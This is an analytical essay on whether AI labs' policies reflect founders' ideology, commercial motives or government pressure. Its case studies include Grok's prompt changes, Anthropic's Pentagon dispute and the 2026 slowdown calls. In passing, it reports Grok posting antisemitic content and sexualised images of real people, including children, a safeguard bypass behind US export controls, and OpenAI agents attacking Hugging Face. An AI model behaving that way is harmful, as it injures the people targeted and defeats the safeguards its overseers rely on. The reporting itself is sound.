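Comparing the same model under different instructions gives better evidence of intent. In 2025 New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used over several months. By 11 July the prompt updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially on government and the economy, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. A version for businesses, without these instructions, gave answers closer to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, a difference that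 neither the training text nor the raters can explain.

Some of the changes followed complaints from Musk. When Grok said misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to "fix" the answer by morning, and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his own concerns (New England Public Media, 2025). But his control was limited, since about a third of Grok's answers moved to the left over the same period, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times, as quoted by FlowingData (2025).

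JD Vance, the vice-president, has warned that the people who build AI will push their politics into every answer. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, replies that the one person caught doing so is Musk. That seems fair on the public evidence about American labs, although Musk's company, xAI, was also easier to catch because it publishes its system prompts.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

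In early July 2025, xAI changed Grok's instructions after Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". Fortune (2025) reported that the new instructions told Grok to assume media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as it could support them. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X.

xAI apologised and blamed a separate update that had accidentally brought back old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI tested the instructions by removing them in turn and identified three as the cause, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply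 like a human and keep things engaging. Together they led it to repeat and reinforce hatred that users had already expressed.

That explanation points to belief, commerce and haste. The line about offending people reflects Musk's view of speech, and the lines about tone and engagement suit a social network that earns money from attention. Restoring old instructions by accident, and not noticing for most of a day, suggests poor testing. Fortune (2025) blamed haste, arguing that Musk had put speed before safety while trying to catch up with OpenAI. xAI launched Grok 4 the same week.

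xAI had an interest in calling the episode an accident, but what it did next is more informative. Its revised instructions still allowed politically incorrect claims, though they now required empirical evidence and not just anecdotes, as The Decoder reported. A company that cared only about its reputation would probably have dropped the idea after such a scandal. Belief therefore seems to explain why xAI wanted a model that would offend people, while haste better explains how it came to praise Hitler.

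### The sexualised images of early 2026

Around the start of 2026, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them undressed or in sexual poses. The New York Times (2026) reported estimates that Grok had posted millions of sexualised images on X within days, including some of children.

Authorities in several countries opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission began an inquiry in February. When xAI's owner, SpaceX, prepared to sell shares to the public, it disclosed in its filing lawsuits, investigations, and more than $500 million set aside for possible losses in court, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). The Jerusalem Post noted that regulators might also cut off access to some markets.

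The European Union went further and amended its AI Act to ban "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, took effect on 2 December 2026.

Free-speech beliefs explain this episode less well than they explain the antisemitic posts. Musk's argument for truth-seeking gives no reason to allow fake pictures of undressed women, because they convey no truth. Commercial motives explain the episode better. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reports that SpaceX's filing describes "Spicy" and "Unhinged" as modes designed to give less reserved output, so sexual content was an intended part of the product. Grok was also far behind its competitors. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Top analyst*, reported that its adoption trailed that of OpenAI and Anthropic even though AI accounted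 for most of SpaceX's estimated value. One of xAI's first responses to the outcry was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers.

Weak oversight made the harm worse. A former employee told The Verge, in an interview that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, that Grok turned to sexual content partly because xAI had let its safety team go, and that little review of the models remained. The former employee also described the company as "stuck in the catch-up phase". This account comes from one anonymous source, but it is consistent with xAI's lack of published safety research.

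Belief may still have influenced how xAI competed. A company that is behind could cut prices or build better tools for programmers, but xAI chose to offer what others refused. That choice probably came more easily to an owner who regards most content rules as censorship. As a result, Grok's behaviour varies by subject in a way that a single attitude to free speech would not predict. For example, Grok was more reluctant than GPT to give an opinion on abortion, but it produced images of strangers undressed when users asked for them.

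## Does ideology predict which uses a company treats as misuse?

xAI's own rules forbade much of what Grok did to photographs of strangers. The acceptable use policy that xAI adopted in January 2025 bars pornographic depictions of real people and sexual content about children. Grok made the images anyway, but a usage policy still shows what a company is prepared to call misuse, which political beliefs could plausibly affect.

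### What every lab forbids

At the end of 2025, the public policies of all five labs banned fraud, sexual material involving children, and help with biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI named biological weapons directly, Meta's policy for its Llama models cited the American statute that outlaws them, and Google's policy covered them through a ban on instructions for making illegal or regulated substances.

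These uses are crimes almost everywhere, and no political party defends them, so ideology explains very little about why companies treat them as misuse, at least in their written rules.

### Where the rules differ

The same policies differ more on uses that divide people politically.

| | Military use | Surveillance | Election campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No weapons design; exceptions for some government customers | No tracking people without consent; no predictive policing | Allowed, except deception and voter targeting |
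| OpenAI | No developing or using weapons; national security work needs approval | No face databases without consent; no live biometric identification in public for policing | Forbidden |
| Google | No specific rule | No tracking people without consent | No misleading claims about democratic processes |
| Meta (Llama) | Forbidden, except for the US government and some allies | No collecting private data without the legal right | No disinformation |
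| xAI | No specific rule beyond weapons of mass destruction | No violating a person's privacy | No specific rule |

The rules on campaigning do not follow the politics of the labs' leaders or staff. OpenAI, whose president has spent millions on elections, has the strictest rule. Anthropic relaxed a similar ban in September 2025 to allow policy research, civic education and political writing.

No lab's policy bans using its models for immigration enforcement, although immigration is one of the subjects that most divide Americans. OpenAI's policy comes closest, by requiring human review of automated decisions about migration.

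The rules on military work have changed most. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it dropped those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. In June 2024 Anthropic began to allow selected government agencies some uses that it denied to other customers, such as analysing foreign intelligence. Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors that November, and Google removed its pledge against weapons in February 2025. The first three changes came while Joe Biden was president, so Donald Trump's return to office cannot explain them. The leaders' politics don't explain the four changes well either, because the labs have quite different leaders and all loosened their rules within about a year.

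### Google's weapons pledge

Google had made the strongest promises. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind until June 2026, writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that when DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, the agreement ruled out military or intelligence use of its technology. In 2018, DeepMind and its founders also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Google's AI principles of the same year ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms.

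On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, co-wrote the post announcing new principles without either prohibition. He later said that the principles had not changed. According to Turner's longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Hassabis argued that Google has to work with governments so that democratic values win out. The company would now ask whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms.

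Turner objects that this is not a principle, because a principle is meant to bind a company before it has a reason to change its mind. He is right that the new test is a much weaker public commitment. A company that decides case by case may still turn work down, but outsiders cannot predict what it will refuse or tell when it has broken its word.

Elon Musk also signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, and xAI has since agreed to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose. A leader's declared opposition to autonomous weapons therefore doesn't reliably predict which contracts their company will accept.

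### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic accepted military work within limits. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but never mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means to enforce the limits.

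In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that, in surveillance, it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. Beyond these practical points, the company said that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

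A more reliable model would weaken the technical case against autonomous weapons, but it would also make mass surveillance more effective, and so more worrying to anyone who fears it. The limit on weapons is at least partly an engineering judgment about safety, while the limit on surveillance depends much more on a political belief about how much power a state should have over its citizens.

None of the four dimensions of ideology measures that belief directly, and views on regulation would have predicted the opposite of what happened. Anthropic wants more government control of AI companies than its competitors do, yet it was the one that refused the government's terms.

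### The ultimatum and the blacklisting

Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

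Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused the company of putting "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives" and mocked its "defective altruism", a reference to the effective altruism movement. He also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

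The formal designation of 3 March was narrower and covered procurement for national security systems. The department used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. The department also gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Amodei also blamed politics. In a memo to his staff that The Information published, he wrote that the department disfavoured Anthropic because the company supported AI regulation, had kept its limits, and had not supported Trump.

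Statements like these show how each side saw the other, or wanted the other to be seen, but they are weak evidence of why Anthropic set the limits. The department had accepted the same limits when it cleared the company for top-secret work, so Anthropic did not invent them to oppose Hegseth. The cost of keeping them is better evidence of conviction. Anthropic estimated in court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

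### Should a company be able to set such limits?

The government's first argument is about accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may do, and voters can remove them, but nobody elected Amodei. If a supplier forbids an operation that the law allows, it is substituting its own judgment for that of elected officials.

There is a practical argument too. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. No commander would want to depend on a phone call during an attack. Michael also warned that a supplier hostile to the department might build hidden biases into a model.

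Anthropic replied that it had never tried to control particular operations, and that the department makes military decisions. The company declined to sell its product for two purposes, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which nobody disputed it could do.

A use can also be lawful without elected representatives having considered and approved it. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports legal experts' view that American agencies may buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI. In practice, that could amount to mass surveillance without any new vote in Congress.

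The argument from democracy is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to punish a company for refusing. It would be stronger if every capable lab imposed the same limits, because the companies would then together be setting military policy, but in 2026 several of Anthropic's competitors were willing to sell.

### Two courts, two answers

In March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic. On 27 August she ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no proper chance to respond, and misused the first of the two laws. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would. She noted that Michael had emailed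 Amodei on 4 March, after the formal designation, to say they were "very close" to a deal. Officials were also discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., which handled the second law, reached the opposite result. It refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had stressed that Anthropic cannot alter a model once the military has installed it. That fear seems to apply more to future versions, although the department tests each new model before using it.

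On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling lets the defence secretary exclude any contractor without "evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to hear the case.

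The designation under the second law therefore still stands. In September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In June the government had also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for a few weeks.

Opinion on the case did not divide neatly by party. Groups that filed briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired senior officers and Catholic theologians. Karen LeCraft Henderson, the judge who dissented, is a Republican appointee, and at the hearing in May she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Someone can oppose the government punishing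 Anthropic and still disagree with the company's limits, so this support is better evidence of views on state power than on autonomous weapons.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits and said its contract protected those limits too. But it had accepted "all lawful use", and some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

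Customers boycotted ChatGPT, employees objected, and at least one senior staff member resigned. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. By May, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, thought the contract seemed to bar the department from using the models for certain kinds of mass surveillance in the United States. OpenAI has published only part of the contract, so other clauses may weaken that restriction.

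Google agreed in April to let the department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The contract says that the department "should not" use the models for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. Experts told Nolan that this wording creates no enforceable duty. Bullock also read the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, Google has no right to veto the department's lawful decisions.

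Google appears to have accepted weaker limits than OpenAI, the opposite of what party politics would predict. OpenAI's president is one of Trump's largest donors, while Google DeepMind's leaders had signed a pledge against autonomous weapons and Google's employees give mostly to Democrats. Only Anthropic fits the simple explanation that left-leaning staff and a sympathetic leader produce stricter rules, and one company is not enough to establish a pattern.

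### When employees object

Google's employees once changed its policy. In 2018, thousands protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Google chose not to renew the contract and published the AI principles that it later weakened.

The protests of 2026 began over immigration. After federal agents shot and killed two people in January, Turner set out to stop Google selling cloud services to the immigration authorities. Google had already ignored a large petition about this. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, suggested that he write to three top executives, and none of them replied. Turner reports no change in those contracts.

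He then turned to the Pentagon negotiations. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. In March, employees of Google and OpenAI, including Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that the brief added to some officials' fears that Google might withdraw from a contract as it had in 2018. The staff's action may have slowed the negotiations, but Google signed a deal the following month.

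Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal that included contract wording and called for a review body to advise the chief scientist. If leaders overruled the review body, all of Google's AI employees would learn of it in a yearly report. Hassabis referred the proposal to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment.

About 600 Google employees signed a letter against the agreement just before the company signed it, and the number later reached roughly a thousand. Google replied that it "proudly" worked with the military, and the contract is not known to have changed. Signatures are an incomplete measure of employee opinion because Google did not announce the deal internally and some employees had never heard of the letter.

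Turner left on 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, also resigned over the contracts, according to TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. DeepMind employees in Britain voted to unionise (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). None of this is known to have changed the agreement either.

Dean left in August. Turner praised him for honouring the 2018 pledge but admitted that no public evidence connected his departure with the Pentagon. The connection looks doubtful, because Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Dean was leaving to start a company in which Google would invest.

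Google's workforce leaned left in both 2018 and 2026, so its politics cannot explain why the first protest succeeded and the second failed. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, blames the second failure on layoffs and a crackdown on internal communication, including the closure of many mailing lists and Google's internal social network. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that scarce skills still give AI researchers political influence, but acknowledges that their resistance seems to have weakened. Protest at OpenAI did bring a promise to renegotiate, but customers were leaving at the same time, so employees may not deserve most of the credit.

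Google still turns down some military work. Turner reports that it stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an internal ethics review. But Google can only review uses it knows about, and Turner expects the Pentagon to tell the company nothing about how the military uses Gemini on classified networks.

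## Could commercial interest or government pressure explain the same pattern?

Google gave up one Pentagon contract in 2018 and signed another in 2026. If the politics of its staff cannot explain both decisions, the obvious alternatives are how much the company stood to earn and what the government wanted at the time. Either could also explain many of the differences between the other labs.

### What each lab sells

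Commercial interest could explain why Anthropic is careful while Meta and xAI permit more. Anthropic's business customers pay for care. A bank that buys a coding assistant needs it to follow instructions, stay out of systems it has no permission to enter, and never embarrass the bank, so a lab that sells to banks has a business reason to study how models deceive people or escape control. Social networks sell their users' attention to advertisers, and shocking material holds attention, so Meta and xAI have a reason to permit more of what their users enjoy.

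Anthropic fits the commercial explanation well. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reported in August that the company's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, partly because of strong demand for its coding tools. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) describes how markets can reward caution. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, almost always become more interested in the practice. A lab whose leaders had no convictions might therefore copy it to compete for recruits.

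Grok provides some of the best evidence for the commercial explanation, because the version for businesses lacked the public version's political instructions. Musk controlled both, so his views alone cannot explain the difference.

Across all five labs, however, a company's customer base is a poor predictor of its approach to safety. Google and Meta both earn most of their money from advertising, yet Google DeepMind has published far more safety research than Meta. OpenAI grew by selling a chatbot to consumers, but it scores almost as well as Anthropic on catastrophic risk. Advertising could also push a company toward looser or stricter content rules, because offensive posts attract attention but advertisers dislike appearing beside them. When large advertisers left X in 2023, Musk told them, with an obscenity, not to come back. He seems to have acted more from conviction or temper than from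 commercial interest.

In Anthropic's case, the order of events also favours belief over commercial interest as the explanation. Amodei dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, about five years before he co-founded the company. The founders may even have chosen to sell to businesses because that suited a cautious lab. If so, statistically adjusting for what each lab sells would remove part of the effect of the founders' beliefs.

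Outside the five labs, commercial interest predicts some positions but not others. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips most labs use, argued against a slowdown and said "Run as fast as you can." Microsoft also profits from demand for AI computing, but its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says there is no way forward without regulation.

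### Is safety advocacy "regulatory capture"?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that keep competitors out. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. He was replying to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared AI to a mysterious creature. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes Sacks as blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming startups. Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

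Sacks argues that frightening claims about AI lead legislators to demand tests, audits and approvals, which cost about the same whatever a company's size. In his view, large labs can afford them and startups cannot, so a few companies come to control the technology. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that he made the same objection to Amodei's latest proposals in December and added that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He also warned in August that a "DMV for AI", named after the offices that license American drivers, would leave models waiting in a queue while China's developers carried on. His alternative is product liability, which lets people sue over harm after it happens (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

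The argument about costs holds for a rule that covers every company. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is about 0.015% of $65 billion, but half of a startup's $20 million revenue.

But the main law that Anthropic supported, California's SB 53, exempts smaller companies. In October 2025, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the exemption covers companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of it. In the example above, the startup would pay nothing and a company just over the threshold would pay 2% of its revenue. Amodei also said that Anthropic had tens of thousands of startups as customers, so harming them would make no sense. Kahn largely agreed with him, noting that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, even if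 big chains find the rules easier to follow.

The exemption is a good answer to concerns about startups, but a weaker one to concerns about mid-sized rivals and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic's name was missing from an open letter about open-source AI in July 2026. Amodei replied that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models, but he did ask for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. He gave national security as a reason, and a crackdown would also protect Anthropic's most valuable products from cheap imitations. Either belief or commercial interest could explain his support for this policy, and outsiders cannot tell which does.

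In September 2026 Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, everyone would know they were after regulatory capture. Anthropic has since let independent evaluators work inside the company, pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. OpenAI shelved a model in September. These steps cost money and no law required them, so the charge of regulatory capture looks weaker by Sacks's own test.

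In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the communication scholar Dave Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was calling for a slower race while it was winning. He added in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public. The sale went ahead in November and valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Karpf's conclusion that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned seems too strong, because a lab that sells reliable software has both moral and commercial reasons to stop its models misbehaving. But he is right that a company with this much at stake should not be the one to judge whether it is cautious enough.

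A joint slowdown is harder to interpret than a lab's own delay. Each lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but any lab that does so alone falls behind, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. A sincere lab would therefore ask for limits that also bind its rivals, but so would a cartel trying to spend less on competing. Amodei writes that coordination would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Hanley and Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. One way to distinguish the motives is to see whether the labs accept outside inspection with real penalties, which a cartel would not need. Karpf notes that bank supervisors, whom Amodei offers as a model, are effective only because the government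 can punish banks.

### Pressure from Washington

Governments can influence labs as customers as well as regulators. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order requiring agencies to buy only language models that satisfy two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers to factual questions and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not slanting answers towards a dogma, and the order's example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion.

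The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned these principles into purchasing rules that December. Its memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require compliance in new contracts and to set up a way for staff to report answers that break the principles. The rules expire after two years unless OMB extends them. In May the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) explained how its contracting officers should apply them.

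These rules are milder than the order's title suggests. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains that the rules prohibit no particular model and mainly require sellers to describe how they built and trained their models. The rules also exempt the Defense Department's national security systems. Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) objects that sellers may evaluate their own models and that existing contracts get little scrutiny.

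Timoneda's audit found that GPT-5.5 still agreed more with liberal users and Grok 4.3 with conservative ones, although models should have become more even-handed by mid-2026 if government pressure had worked. Companies' public statements are easier to connect with that pressure. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* treats Anthropic's October 2025 statement as an answer to Sacks. In the statement, Amodei cited a conservative think tank's finding that Claude was less biased than most competitors, and he listed several policies that he and Trump agreed on.

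Government pressure also overlaps with developers' ideology, because one group of technologists can impose its views on the rest through the state. Two years before "truth-seeking" appeared in the order, Musk used the phrase to describe the AI he wanted to build. Sacks came to the White House from technology investing.

Governments have also redefined safety for their own institutions. In February 2025 Britain's Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. Both bodies kept working on cyberattacks and weapons. A centre-left government and a Republican one had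 narrowed the term in much the same way, which party ideology does not predict. Britain may, however, have wanted to please Washington.

The labs did not consistently follow the governments' lead. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework between the two announcements, which fits the government explanation, but Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework three months after the American change.

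### The June 2026 export controls

On his first day back in office, Trump promised to free AI from government constraints. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by May 2026 his White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models because they had become so good at finding security flaws in software.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to deny its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It had no quick way to check customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the concern seemed to be a way around the model's safeguards that revealed a few minor, already known flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws. It agreed that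 the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a fair process set out in law by Congress.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export law as the likely basis for the directive. The Commerce Department often uses that law to send chip companies private letters requiring licences for certain customers, but it had never used the power so broadly. The article also reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted months earlier. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the view that officials wanted to hurt a company they disliked and were not really frightened by the model.

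Retaliation is possible, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Two weeks later the White House also asked OpenAI, whose president is a major Trump donor, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, publicly criticised the restrictions. His objection protected a company he had attacked for months, which suggests that his dislike of regulation is sincere.

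The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that both models were available again the next day. While the controls were in force, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the behaviour that worried officials, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This is the clearest case of government pressure changing a lab's safeguards, and the change took less than three weeks. The Center for American Progress calls the resulting system licensing that is voluntary only in name.

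### Where the state defines safety

In China, the government's definition of safety leaves developers little choice. Chinese rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid material that encourages people to overthrow the state or damages national unity.

A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 safety risks, from subversion and pornography to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The developer must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first bank and at most 5% of a sample from the second. The second bank includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model that avoids every sensitive subject would fail. Kahn also describes China's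 rules on labelling AI-generated content as stricter than America's.

Under Chinese law, a founder who believes in free speech and one who supports censorship must release models that refuse the same political questions. Researchers who looked only at those refusals would find that founders' beliefs had no effect, because the law left founders no choice. Founders can still choose how their models handle topics the law doesn't cover. DeepSeek's model gave American conservatives and liberals almost opposite answers on abortion, and it is hard to see what Chinese regulators would gain from that.

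### Why a change after an election proves little

Meta loosened its moderation rules two weeks before Trump returned to office. Zuckerberg may have wanted to do so for years and finally felt free to act, or he may have feared punishment or hoped for favours. Any of these motives would explain both the change and its timing.

Suppose an observer thinks that belief, fear and opportunism are equally likely, and that each would produce such a change with a probability of 0.8. After the change, the probability of belief is:

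(1/3 × 0.8) / (1/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.8) = 1/3

The observer has learned nothing about the motive. Other evidence could separate the three, because they lead to different expectations:

| Evidence | Belief | Fear | Opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leader argued for earlier | The same policy | Could be anything | Could be anything |
| A new government that neither threatens nor rewards | Policy stays | Policy reverses if it was costly | Policy reverses if it was costly |
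| The policy starts losing money | Policy stays, at least for a time | Policy stays while the threat lasts | Policy goes unless favours make up the loss |

Zuckerberg had praised free expression but also started the fact-checking programme, so his earlier record is mixed evidence. Democrats won Congress in November 2026, but Trump remains president, so a real test of whether Meta would change back may not come before 2029.

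### The convergence of 2026

In the summer of 2026, people with very different politics began asking for a way to slow AI development if necessary. On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to help build the tools to do so. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller labs. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 a day later. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

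The leaders went further on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay that morning calling for slower development. Musk, who had stayed out of the industry's other recent calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed soon afterwards, and Hassabis said that evening that the direction was correct. Zuckerberg did not join them, although some Meta employees had signed the July letter.

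Politics cannot explain why four leaders changed position within weeks of one another, because Amodei's politics had not changed since the spring and, as far as anyone knows, neither had the others'. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, both of which all four leaders knew about: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

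New evidence can lead people to support the same policy even when they still disagree about the risk. Suppose one leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, another puts it at 20%, and each would support a slowdown above 10%. Both then see evidence that is 20 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The first leader's odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, or about 17%, and the second's rise from 1:4 to 5:1, or about 83%. Both now support a slowdown, although their estimates are still far apart.

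A less flattering explanation is that the industry was responding to government pressure. The midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators wanted to act, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. If the leaders hoped to please politicians, they had little success. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with them. Others in Washington thought the warnings were excessive. Sacks said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear was "becoming a panic".

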